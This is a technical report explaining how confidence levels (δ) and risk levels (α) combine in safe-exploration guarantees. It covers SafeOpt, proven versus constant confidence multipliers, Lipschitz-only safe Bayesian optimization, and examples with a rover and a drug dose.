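# Epistemic confidence and aleatoric chance in safe exploration guarantees

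## What are the two probabilities in a safety guarantee?

Safe exploration is the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable. A drone learning to fly or a rover learning to cross rough ground has to try actions whose effects nobody can fully predict, and some of them could wreck it. Researchers design learning algorithms ("learners") and prove theorems that bound the harm done during learning. Nearly all of these theorems hold only "with high probability". The phrase has two meanings, and a given theorem may involve either or both.

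Suppose a rover must cross a narrow ledge, and its operators may not know where the rock is firm. Each spot either bears the rover's weight or does not, and a few careful tests would show which. But the rover may also slip on rock it has crossed a hundred times, because dust and small vibrations change its wheels' grip from one crossing to the next. More crossings give a better estimate of how often it slips but do not stop it slipping.

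The doubt about firm rock is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing a fixed fact about the environment and can be reduced with data. The chance of slipping is aleatoric uncertainty (engineers often write "aleatory"), which remains in the outcomes even when the environment's probabilities are known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili gives even odds in both cases, but a dictionary removes only the uncertainty about the word. Both ideas are about as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find them in Pascal, who worked with Fermat on dividing the stakes of an interrupted game of chance and soon afterwards treated belief in God as a bet on a fact that either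 holds or does not.

### The terms

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one setting from a menu and observes a score, usually a noisy one, and no choice affects the options available next. A Markov decision process adds states. Each action moves the system to a new state, and the transition kernel P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Choosing a wheel speed for a test track is a bandit problem, while steering along the ledge is a Markov decision process, because a bad turn leaves the rover badly placed for the next one.

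A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy, and H is its length. The safety function g is fixed but unknown, and a setting or state x is safe when g(x) ≥ 0.

The learner represents what it has found out so far as a confidence set, which contains the environments that the data have not ruled out at level 1−δ. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the learner runs a policy only if, under every dynamics still in the set, the system respects all constraints and returns to a region already established as safe. The confidence event occurs when every bound the learner uses, in every round, contains the truth, and the confidence level 1−δ is the probability of that event.

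The chance in the environment is the violation probability q_P(π), the probability that one trajectory of policy π breaks the safety condition under kernel P. A chance constraint requires q_P(π) to be at most α, the allowed risk, over the whole run. For example, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constrains the probability that the state stays in the safe set at all times, which is more demanding than a limit on each step separately.

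Much of the literature instead uses an expected-cost constraint, which keeps the average total safety cost of a trajectory within a budget. This differs from a chance constraint because a rover that scrapes a wheel on every run can have the same average cost as one that falls off the ledge once in a thousand runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the budget does imply the chance constraint for a suitable choice of cost, such as 1 for every unsafe step. The average number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of having at least one, so a budget of α keeps that probability at or below α. The chance constraint does not imply the budget, because a policy that rarely becomes unsafe but then stays unsafe for many steps can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the budget. *A Survey of Constraint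 Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes a stricter form, in which the total cost of a trajectory must stay under a threshold with probability 1.

### The two-level guarantee

With these terms, a guarantee that covers both kinds of uncertainty fits on one line:

Pr[ q_P(π_n) ≤ α for every round n ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here π_n is the policy the learner runs in round n. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy the learner runs has violation probability at most α.

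The inner probability, q, is the fraction of runs that would end in a violation if one policy were run many times in the true environment. The outer probability usually refers to randomness in the data the learner collects. If many copies of the learner explored identical environments, each collecting its own noisy observations, at least a fraction 1−δ of them would never run a policy whose q exceeds α. The theorem doesn't limit the risk for the others. For example, with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a learner may wreck the rover in one run out of a hundred even if all its bounds are correct, and may wreck it in every run if they are wrong.

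The proof behind such a guarantee is often short. Suppose the learner only runs policies whose violation probability is at most α under every kernel in its confidence set. If the true kernel is in the set, then the true violation probability is also at most α. The guarantee can therefore fail only if the true kernel is outside the set, which happens with probability at most δ. Most of the work is in building a set small enough that some policies are still permitted.

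Structural engineers distinguish the same two layers. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) attributes aleatory uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer. Its simplest example is a part with random strength (mean 50, standard deviation 10) under a random load (mean 20, standard deviation 4). The part fails when the safety function, strength minus load, falls below zero. If strength and load are normally distributed, this happens with probability 0.0027. The calculation gives a single number only because all four parameters are known. With a mean strength of 45, the probability would be about 0.010, nearly four times as high. An engineer who is unsure of the mean therefore has a range of failure probabilities, and has to state how confident she is in that range.

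*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller example, in which a drone must reach a goal without leaving a safe region, in random wind and with a mass known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. There is no information about which masses are likelier, so the paper puts no probability on the mass and looks for a controller that succeeds with at least the required probability at every mass in the interval. The guarantee also has a confidence probability because the distribution of the wind is unknown and its effects are estimated from samples.

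Without the outer level, a controller can fall short of its computed guarantee. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, a follow-up by Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023), compares two controllers on a simulated aircraft in turbulence. One was computed from plain frequency estimates of the transition probabilities, the other from intervals around those estimates that hold at a stated confidence level. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the first controller reached its goal much less often than predicted, while the second always did at least as well as its computed lower bound.

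Mestres and colleagues give a looser guarantee of the same two-level form. Starting from a safe policy, they limit the violation probability over a series of policy updates to the allowed risk plus a margin, with a stated confidence. Collecting more runs shrinks the margin but does not remove the part that comes from bias in the learner's estimates. To compensate, they tighten the constraint by the margin in advance. They also tested the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though those experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theorem.

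Which of the two probabilities a problem calls for depends on what is unknown and what is random:

| | Transitions deterministic | Transitions random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Environment known** | Neither: a policy is safe or it is not | The violation probability q_P(π), which must be at most α |
| **Environment unknown** | The probability δ that the learner's bounds are wrong | Both δ and α |

The top row assumes a policy that does not choose at random and, in the left-hand cell, a known starting state. Otherwise some chance remains even when the transitions are deterministic. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for safe Bayesian optimization, belongs in the lower left cell because the safety function is fixed and only the measurements of it are noisy. Its guarantee includes δ because of that noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an idealized learner with noise-free data that permanently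 rules out any hypothesis that gets an example wrong. All its uncertainty is epistemic, and it needs no δ if its initial hypotheses include the true one.

### Where the line falls depends on the model

Suppose ice covers the ledge on one morning in ten, and the rover slips on 11 percent of icy crossings and 1 percent of dry ones. A model that leaves out ice has a single slip probability of 2 percent, and no amount of experience lowers it. If the rover has an ice sensor, the model's state can include "icy" or "dry", and the rover can wait for a dry morning, which reduces the risk of a crossing to 1 percent. Part of what the first model treated as chance was uncertainty about whether the ledge was icy, which the sensor removes.

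The drawback of the sensor is that there are now two slip probabilities to learn, and only a tenth of the crossings provide any information about the icy one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state that adding features to the description tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise treats measuring additional features as the practical way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

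Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss can therefore change category once somebody knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it lands. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, say the same of dice but not of radioactive decay, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model can predict a definite outcome.

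*Treatment of Uncertainty*, published by the National Academies Press, compares two ways of modelling the earthquake hazard at a site. One scatters earthquakes at random over a region, and the other posits individual faults whose number, positions and stresses are uncertain. The average hazard is about the same in both, but the epistemic share is much greater in the second, so any decision that rests on that share depends on a choice between two legitimate models. For the same reason, an allowed risk α in safe exploration means little without the description of the state that goes with it. Two rovers with the same α have different guarantees if only one of them has an ice sensor.

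### The dispute over the two categories

Recent papers question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are sharply distinct even after the model is fixed. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the probability of a yes-or-no event to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. Both definitions have serious defenders. The same paper cites experiments in which estimates of the two supposedly separate uncertainties rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

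*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to researchers using the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for half a dozen distinct quantities. It instead starts from a decision and a loss function, and defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects even from the best available action. The reducible part is how much the decision-maker expects new data to lower that loss.

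In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) raises the objection most relevant to exploration. Young constructs a problem with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the second, the label equals a hidden bit. For a label in the second region, the field's usual measure (the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label) classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of data from the first region reduces it. One observation from the second region removes it entirely. Young concludes that there are three classes: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from somewhere else reduces.

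Young's third class is common in safe exploration, where the learner may not collect data wherever it likes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for safe policies that form disconnected regions. The learner can identify only the region it reaches through safe steps, so a safe region beyond an uncertain one may stay unknown permanently. Data can still reduce epistemic uncertainty in such cases, but the safety condition may forbid collecting the data needed.

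The dispute leaves the two-level guarantee mostly intact. The guarantee requires a fixed kernel, a random trajectory and a valid confidence set, and it never divides total uncertainty into two shares. The weak point is the confidence set. Many practitioners measure epistemic uncertainty by how much an ensemble of separately trained networks disagrees, but Young proves that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. A confidence set built from such an ensemble therefore doesn't justify the 1−δ confidence level.

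An exploring learner should keep the two probabilities apart because it can put off the crossing and test the rock first. The distinction makes no difference to a single bet with no chance to peek. As the earthquake panel observes, a rational bettor offers the same odds on a coin before the flip and after it, while the result is hidden.

### Symbols that change meaning

The phrase "with high probability" means different things in different papers. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses it for the confidence event across all episodes, while *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses it for a trajectory staying safe over a set horizon, which depends on chance in the environment.

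Papers also use the symbol δ for different probabilities. In safe Bayesian optimization, δ is the probability that the learner's bounds fail. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is the largest permitted probability of reaching an unsafe state. In the early and influential *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), δ is the minimum probability of returning home that a policy must achieve, so a cautious policy needs a δ close to 1. Using δ = 0.05 from SafeOpt there would require only a 5% chance of returning. From here on, this report uses δ for the probability of confidence failure and, following *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020), α for the allowed risk.

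| Work | Symbol | Meaning there | Cautious value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt | δ | Probability that the bounds fail | Near 0 |
| Mestres and colleagues | δ | Allowed violation probability of a trajectory | Near 0 |
| Mestres and colleagues | δ̄ | Confidence failure at one policy update | Near 0 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | δ | Required probability of returning home | Near 1 |
| Badings and colleagues, on the drone | λ | Required probability of success | Near 1 |
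| Badings and colleagues, on the drone | β | Confidence probability | Near 1 |
| Badings and colleagues, on the drone | α | Unknown model parameter | Not a risk level |

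## What does "with probability 1−δ" cover in safe bandits and safe Bayesian optimization?

A safe bandit problem involves δ but not α because it has no random trajectory and its safety function g gives each setting one fixed value. In Bayesian optimization, the branch of bandit research for expensive trials, the learner fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next.

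*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) added a safety requirement. One example was therapy for spinal cord injuries, where physicians look for the pattern of electrical stimulation that best activates the muscles, but some patterns cause pain. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best setting but tries only settings that are safe according to its bounds.

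### How SafeOpt works

In the original version of SafeOpt, a setting is safe when its reward reaches a threshold, so the safety measure g is the reward minus the threshold. SafeOpt needs a safe seed, a small set of settings the user already knows to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L such that g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most L times the distance d(x, x′) between the settings.

The learner models g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two settings correlate, and nearby settings usually correlate strongly. After some measurements, the model supplies a mean μ(x), which is the current estimate of g(x), and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the settings already tried and large far from them. The learner then uses the interval

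μ(x) ± β σ(x)

where the multiplier β sets how cautious it is. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the interval for every setting and intersect it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so that bounds can tighten but never loosen. Call the ends ℓ(x) and u(x).
2. Certify a new setting x′ if some setting x in the certified safe set has ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. In words, even if g(x) is as low as the bound permits and g falls as steeply as L permits, x′ is still safe.
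3. Within the certified set, find the expanders, where a favourable measurement could certify something new, and the settings that could still turn out to be the best.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest interval, and update the model.

SafeOpt includes expanders because reaching a good setting may require trying poor ones first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the certified set and got stuck at a local optimum.

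*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which first expands the certified set and then optimizes inside it. StageOpt allows several safety functions separate from the reward, and certifies a setting only if it passes all of them. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) has a cruder first stage, which tries random settings from a known safe set and uses the results to certify a larger one. All three algorithms rely on the same kind of interval, so their guarantees depend on the choice of β.

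### What sets the width of the bounds

If β is too small, the intervals miss the truth and the learner certifies unsafe settings. If it is too large, the learner certifies nothing beyond the seed. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that in round t the following value is large enough:

β_t = B + R √( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

- B is an upper bound on the norm of g. Every kernel comes with a norm for functions, known as the RKHS norm (after "reproducing kernel Hilbert space"), which is larger for functions that are tall or vary sharply by the standards of that kernel.
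- R describes the measurement noise. Large errors must be at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- γ_{t−1} is the maximum information gain, the most that t−1 measurements could reveal about g if the learner placed them as informatively as possible. For smooth kernels it grows slowly with t.
- δ is the probability of confidence failure. It enters through a logarithm, so extra confidence costs little: going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0005 adds only 4.6 inside the inner bracket.

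The 2015 SafeOpt paper used a much looser formula from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009). Its multiplier of σ is the square root of 2B + 300γ_t ln³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm. For a function of norm 2, noise of scale 1, an information gain of 3 and δ = 0.05, the older multiplier in round 10 is about 366, and the newer one is about 5.7. With a multiplier of 366, a learner could hardly ever certify anything. Researchers are still tightening these bounds, and *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives one that accounts for changes in the noise variance from round to round.

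### A worked example

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version of β that a program can compute directly. It goes back to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis and replaces the worst-case γ with a term that depends on the settings the learner has actually tried:

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

K is the table of kernel values between the tried settings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance in the model.

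Suppose a rover can drive at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 metres per second and so on, and g is its grip margin at each speed. The operators know that 1.0 is safe. The kernel is exp(−(x−x′)²/2), the norm bound is B = 2, the noise scale is R = 0.1, λ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With this kernel, a norm of at most 2 keeps the slope of g at or below 2, so L = 2. To certify the next speed, 0.2 higher, the learner needs a lower bound on g of at least 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 at the current speed.

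| Latest reading | μ there | σ there | β | Lower bound | Newly certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, at speed 1.0 | 0.990 | 0.0995 | 5.26 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| 0.8, at speed 1.2 | 0.829 | 0.0911 | 5.52 | 0.33 | None |
| 0.8, at speed 1.2 again | 0.816 | 0.0673 | 5.60 | 0.44 | 1.4 |

After the second reading, the best estimate of the margin at 1.2 is 0.83, far above zero, but the lower bound is too low to certify 1.4. The learner measures 1.2 again because the interval there is still the widest. This shrinks σ and raises the lower bound past 0.4.

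A smaller δ makes the learner gather more evidence before trying a new speed, but it does not change how safe that speed is. With δ = 0.001, the first reading would give β = 6.29 and a lower bound of 0.36, and the learner would have to measure 1.0 again before it could try 1.2.

### One event for the whole run

The confidence event is that the interval contains g(x) for every setting x in every round t. The safety proof for StageOpt, which works for SafeOpt too, assumes this event and proceeds by induction. The seed is safe by assumption. Suppose everything certified up to the previous round is safe, and the learner now certifies x′ on the strength of x. Then

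0 ≤ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ g(x′).

The first inequality is the certification rule, the second holds because the interval contains g(x), and the third follows from the limit on the slope. So x′ is also safe. The argument doesn't use probability. If the event holds, every evaluation is safe, however long the run lasts.

If the event fails, the theorem guarantees nothing. The run may still be safe, because the faulty interval may belong to a setting that is safe anyway. But if a false lower bound leads the learner to certify an unsafe setting, the published algorithm never removes it, because the bounds never loosen and the certified set never shrinks. In StageOpt's second stage, the learner always chooses the certified setting with the highest upper bound on reward. If that setting is unsafe, the learner may choose it in every remaining round and cause a violation each time.

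So δ bounds the probability that a run contains any unsafe rounds, not the rate of accidents per round. Suppose many learners each run for 1,000 rounds with δ = 0.05. If δ were a rate, a typical run would contain about 50 unsafe rounds. Under the theorem, at least 95% of runs contain none, and the rest may contain any number up to 1,000. The average per run could be 50 in both cases, but an operator with a single rover would probably see about 50 unsafe rounds in the first case and none in the second.

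A true per-round guarantee is weaker than one for the whole run, and extending it to the whole run requires a much stricter limit on the risk in each round. One StageOpt experiment included a comparison with constrained expected improvement, a method that controls the risk of each step separately. Matching a δ of 0.1 over 100 rounds meant limiting that method's risk to 0.001 per step, which made it so cautious that it failed to find the best setting.

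#### How one δ can cover every round

A textbook interval covers one setting after a fixed plan of measurements. SafeOpt's intervals must hold for all settings at once and over an unlimited number of rounds, even though the learner's choice of each setting depends on earlier noise. For a function drawn from the Gaussian-process prior and a finite set of settings, Srinivas and colleagues solve this by dividing δ among the rounds. Round t receives a fraction 6/(π²t²) of δ, so round 1 gets 61% and round 10 gets 0.6%, and the shares of infinitely many rounds add up to exactly δ. β therefore rises slowly over time. For 100 settings and δ = 0.05, the multiplier goes from 4.0 in round 1 to 6.6 in round 1,000.

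Chowdhury and Gopalan use a single inequality to cover every round and every setting, so they do not divide δ among the rounds. They construct a quantity from the noise that behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets a favourable bet. The probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, and the bounds can fail only if it does.

Trials within a run share one confidence event, so they are weak evidence about δ. The StageOpt team tested their method on a patient with tetraplegia in 564 trials over ten weeks, and the algorithm never chose an unsafe stimulation pattern. This result is encouraging for that patient's therapy, but it counts as only one success in a test of the confidence level.

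### Two readings of the theorem

A probability statement needs something random, but g is fixed. In one paper, Srinivas and colleagues give two answers to what is random, with separate theorems for each. They studied maximizing reward without a safety constraint, but SafeOpt relies on the same confidence intervals.

In the frequentist reading, g is fixed and only the measurement noise is random, as in the case of many copies of the learner in identical environments. The theorem applies to every g whose norm is at most B. The guarantees for SafeOpt and StageOpt are of this type. The algorithm still uses a Gaussian process to calculate μ and σ, which Chowdhury and Gopalan call "only an aid to algorithm design".

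In the Bayesian reading, g is a random draw from the Gaussian process, so each copy of the learner explores a different g. The confidence level 1−δ is an average over both g and the noise. For a particular g, the bounds may fail with probability much higher than δ, provided that the prior makes such functions rare.

The two readings differ when measurements have no noise. If R = 0, Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula reduces to β = B, and δ disappears, as it does for any noise-free learner whose assumptions are correct. Under the Bayesian reading δ stays, because even after perfect measurements at a few settings, the values between them still depend on the draw from the prior.

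Neither theorem implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn from a Gaussian process has infinite norm with probability 1, because typical draws are rougher than the functions the norm bound allows. The StageOpt paper nonetheless treats the two assumptions as equivalent. Its theorems assume a bounded norm, but its conclusion describes functions sampled from Gaussian processes.

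Under either reading, δ expresses confidence about a fixed fact. The frequentist δ comes from random sensor noise, but that noise affects only the readings. It can mislead the learner about whether 1.4 metres per second is safe, but it cannot make a safe speed harmful. Under the Bayesian reading, the draw from the prior happens once, before the first round. Suppose the evidence leaves a 5% probability that a certain speed is unsafe. If the rover drives at that speed a hundred times, the probability of any violation is still 5%, since either every trial is unsafe or none is. If each trial instead had an independent 5% chance of a slip, the probability of at least one slip would be 99.4%. SafeOpt's theorem does not cover outcomes that vary randomly from trial to trial like this.

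### The norm bound that nobody knows

Both the proof and the algorithm need a number for B, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that in practice nobody can supply one. It is usually harmless to assume that g has some finite norm. Sui and colleagues noted in 2015 that every function does on a finite set of settings with a suitable kernel. The norm can be thought of as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but this doesn't give an engineer a value to look up or measure. Measurements can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, because the function could always have a sharp dip between the measured settings, and a sharp enough dip makes the norm arbitrarily large.

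In ordinary bandit problems this is at most a nuisance. Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing the bound and doubling it when necessary. If the guess is too low, the learner loses some reward but recovers. In safe exploration, the rover may be wrecked before the learner raises the guess.

Most programmers have therefore ignored the formula and used a constant. Fiedler and colleagues found β = 2 in the software behind *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which tunes the controllers of small drones, and in SafeMDP, an extension of the method to Markov decision processes. Others have used 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation that used a proven bound. The value 2 is appealing because μ ± 2σ is roughly the familiar 95% interval. But this interval covers only a single setting at a single time, and only if g is a draw from the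 prior. In the rover example, the proven β was above 5 throughout. A constant β = 2 would have certified 1.4 after one reading at 1.2 instead of two, and the 1−δ guarantee would no longer apply.

Some SafeOpt variants also drop the Lipschitz constant and certify a setting whenever its own lower bound is at least zero, so β is the only remaining safeguard against certifying an unsafe setting.

#### What happens with the wrong β

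To test whether the bounds fail in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. They used the correct kernel and set β = 2. On average, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum possible for that average (about 4,450). So for most functions, the intervals either held nearly every time or failed nearly every time. Someone who happened to test a function for which they held would not discover the problem by repeating the experiment with new noise.

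They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with several choices of β. A run counts as a violation if the learner tries any unsafe setting. When β came from a proven formula, they set δ = 0.01, so at most 1% of the runs on each function should be violations. They measured performance as the fraction of the gap between the safety threshold and the function's maximum that the learner closed.

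| Method | Violations, average over functions | Violations, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, proven β, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
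| Lipschitz-only method | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With β = 2 and the least favourable function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The row for B = 2.5 is more instructive because it uses the proven formula and only the norm bound is wrong. The violation rate there averages 0.859% over the functions, which appears consistent with a δ of 1%, but it is 13.38% on one function. The frequentist theorem guarantees a rate of at most 1% on each function separately, which matters because a user has only one function.

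The correct bound eliminated the violations, but almost a third of the runs did not start. Doubling B as a precaution raised that fraction to about two thirds. A user who doesn't know the norm therefore cannot simply pick a very large B.

A wrong kernel can lead to unsafe choices even when B is right. SafeOpt again tried unsafe settings when Fiedler and colleagues made the model's length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that g varies more gently than it does.

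These experiments use artificial functions, and the paper acknowledges that constant multipliers have worked well on real robots. Its objection concerns what that success can justify. An engineer who finds a good β by trial and error has already accepted some failures, whereas SafeOpt is meant for problems in which even one failure is unacceptable. If a crash only wastes an afternoon, a method that tolerates a few crashes will usually find a better setting.

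### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), which removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It assumes a safe seed, a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at setting x, the learner certifies x′ if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

Since the error is at most E, g(x) is at least y − E, and the slope limit then bounds how much lower g can be at nearby settings. The proof has the same inductive form as SafeOpt's, but every step is certain. If the assumptions are true, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, and there is no δ in the guarantee.

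The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to try next. A poorly chosen kernel or β can slow the search but can no longer cause a violation, so users may adjust β freely, even during a run. Suppose the rover's sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3. The first reading of 1.0 gives a lower bound of 0.7 and certifies 1.2. One reading of 0.8 at 1.2 then gives a lower bound of 0.5, which certifies 1.4. LoSBO doesn't average repeated readings, so measuring the same speed again helps only if a later reading is higher.

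The shorter paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), defends the new assumptions on practical grounds. A Lipschitz constant L is a maximum rate of change in units engineers already use, and they may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. Nobody has a comparable method for the RKHS norm. The original SafeOpt also required L, so relative to it, LoSBO replaces the norm bound with a bound on the noise.

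Others are less comfortable with L. The StageOpt paper warns that an accurate estimate may be hard to obtain in practice, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes most existing methods because their regularity assumptions add another critical parameter. A learner cannot safely estimate L as it goes, because it would need measurements at settings it has not yet certified as safe. The experiments do not resolve this disagreement, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which no real user could do. They also set E to twice the actual noise limit to avoid false alarms from low readings at safe settings. The zero in the table confirms that LoSBO is safe when its assumptions hold, but it does not show how often an engineer's estimate of L would be too low.

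LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach, because that proof depends on how the Gaussian process and the certified set interact. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though they found none in their tests.

The limit on the noise is also a restriction, because normally distributed errors have no maximum. If an engineer sets E at three standard deviations, each reading has about a 0.13% chance of being too high by more than E, and 100 independent readings have about a 13% chance of including at least one such error. Each such error gives the learner a false lower bound, which may certify something unsafe. Normally distributed noise therefore requires a confidence level, and the user again has to choose a δ for the whole run.

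## What if the safety outcome of a single trial is itself random?

In safe Bayesian optimization, each trial of a setting x produces a reading

y = g(x) + noise.

So far the noise has come from the sensor, but the same equation also describes trials whose actual outcomes vary. Suppose y is the rover's grip margin on one drive at speed x, and the rover slips whenever the margin falls below zero. If the noise is dust under the wheels, a reading of −0.1 means the rover slipped, but if the noise is sensor error, the rover may have gripped.

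Let g(x) be 0.5 and let the noise follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.4. The average margin is above zero, so SafeOpt can certify this speed with enough readings. If the noise all comes from sensor error, no drive at this speed ends in a slip. If it all comes from dust, about 10.6% of drives do, because zero lies 1.25 standard deviations below the average. Over 20 drives, the probability of at least one slip is then 89%.

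More data reduce the standard error of g(x) from 0.04 after 100 readings to 0.004 after 10,000, but the slip rate stays at 10.6%.

Sensor error and dust produce the same spread in the readings, so one sensor's readings aren't enough to tell them apart. A second sensor with independent errors would distinguish them, because sensor error makes the two readings of the same drive differ, while dust moves both together. Real noise is often a mixture. If the sensor error has standard deviation 0.24 and the dust 0.32, the readings still have standard deviation 0.4, but the slip rate is 5.9%.

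Most of the literature treats all the noise as measurement error. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, allow noise that depends on the setting and occasionally produces very large errors, as radar and network delays can. They draw many samples from the noise distribution and use the largest as a bound on the error. Their guarantee nests one probability inside another, as the two-level guarantee does, but the inner probability concerns the size of the measurement error. A setting still counts as safe when g(x) ≥ 0, whatever happens on a particular trial.

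### A dose that harms some patients

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) applies the same framework to clinical trials. In its model, toxicity is an unknown function that rises with the dose and must stay at or below a threshold. But for many side effects, a patient either has the reaction or does not, and the dose determines only the probability.

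Suppose a trial permits doses with a toxicity probability of up to 20%, and one dose has a probability of 10%. The dose meets the limit, but about three of 30 patients will react to it, and the probability of at least one reaction is 96%. Three reactions in 30 patients give an upper bound of 24% on the toxicity probability at 95% confidence, so the learner cannot yet certify the dose. Thirty reactions in 300 patients lower the bound to about 13%, which is enough to certify the dose, but the next patient still has a 10% chance of a reaction.

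In this example the safety function already accounts for chance, because g(x) is 0.2 minus the toxicity probability at dose x. If the learner's bounds on this g hold with probability 1−δ, the result is a two-level guarantee with α = 0.2, in which each patient counts as a trajectory of length 1. The rover's operators could likewise define g from the slip probability instead of the average margin. But the learner would then observe only whether the rover slips, which is less informative than a measured margin. It would also still need a norm bound, now on the function that relates speed to slip probability.

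Losalka and Scarlett also consider finding the best dose for each set of patient characteristics, such as age group. If most reactions occur in older patients, adding age to the model explains part of the 10% by a fact the doctor can look up instead of by chance, as the ice sensor did for the rover.

### Which probability does a constraint limit?

*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) proposes minimizing the expected cost while satisfying the constraints with high probability. That probability can refer to epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (2023) separates the two. If observations of a constraint have no noise, a setting either satisfies the constraint or does not. If they have known Gaussian noise, the user chooses a confidence level to account for the aleatoric uncertainty.

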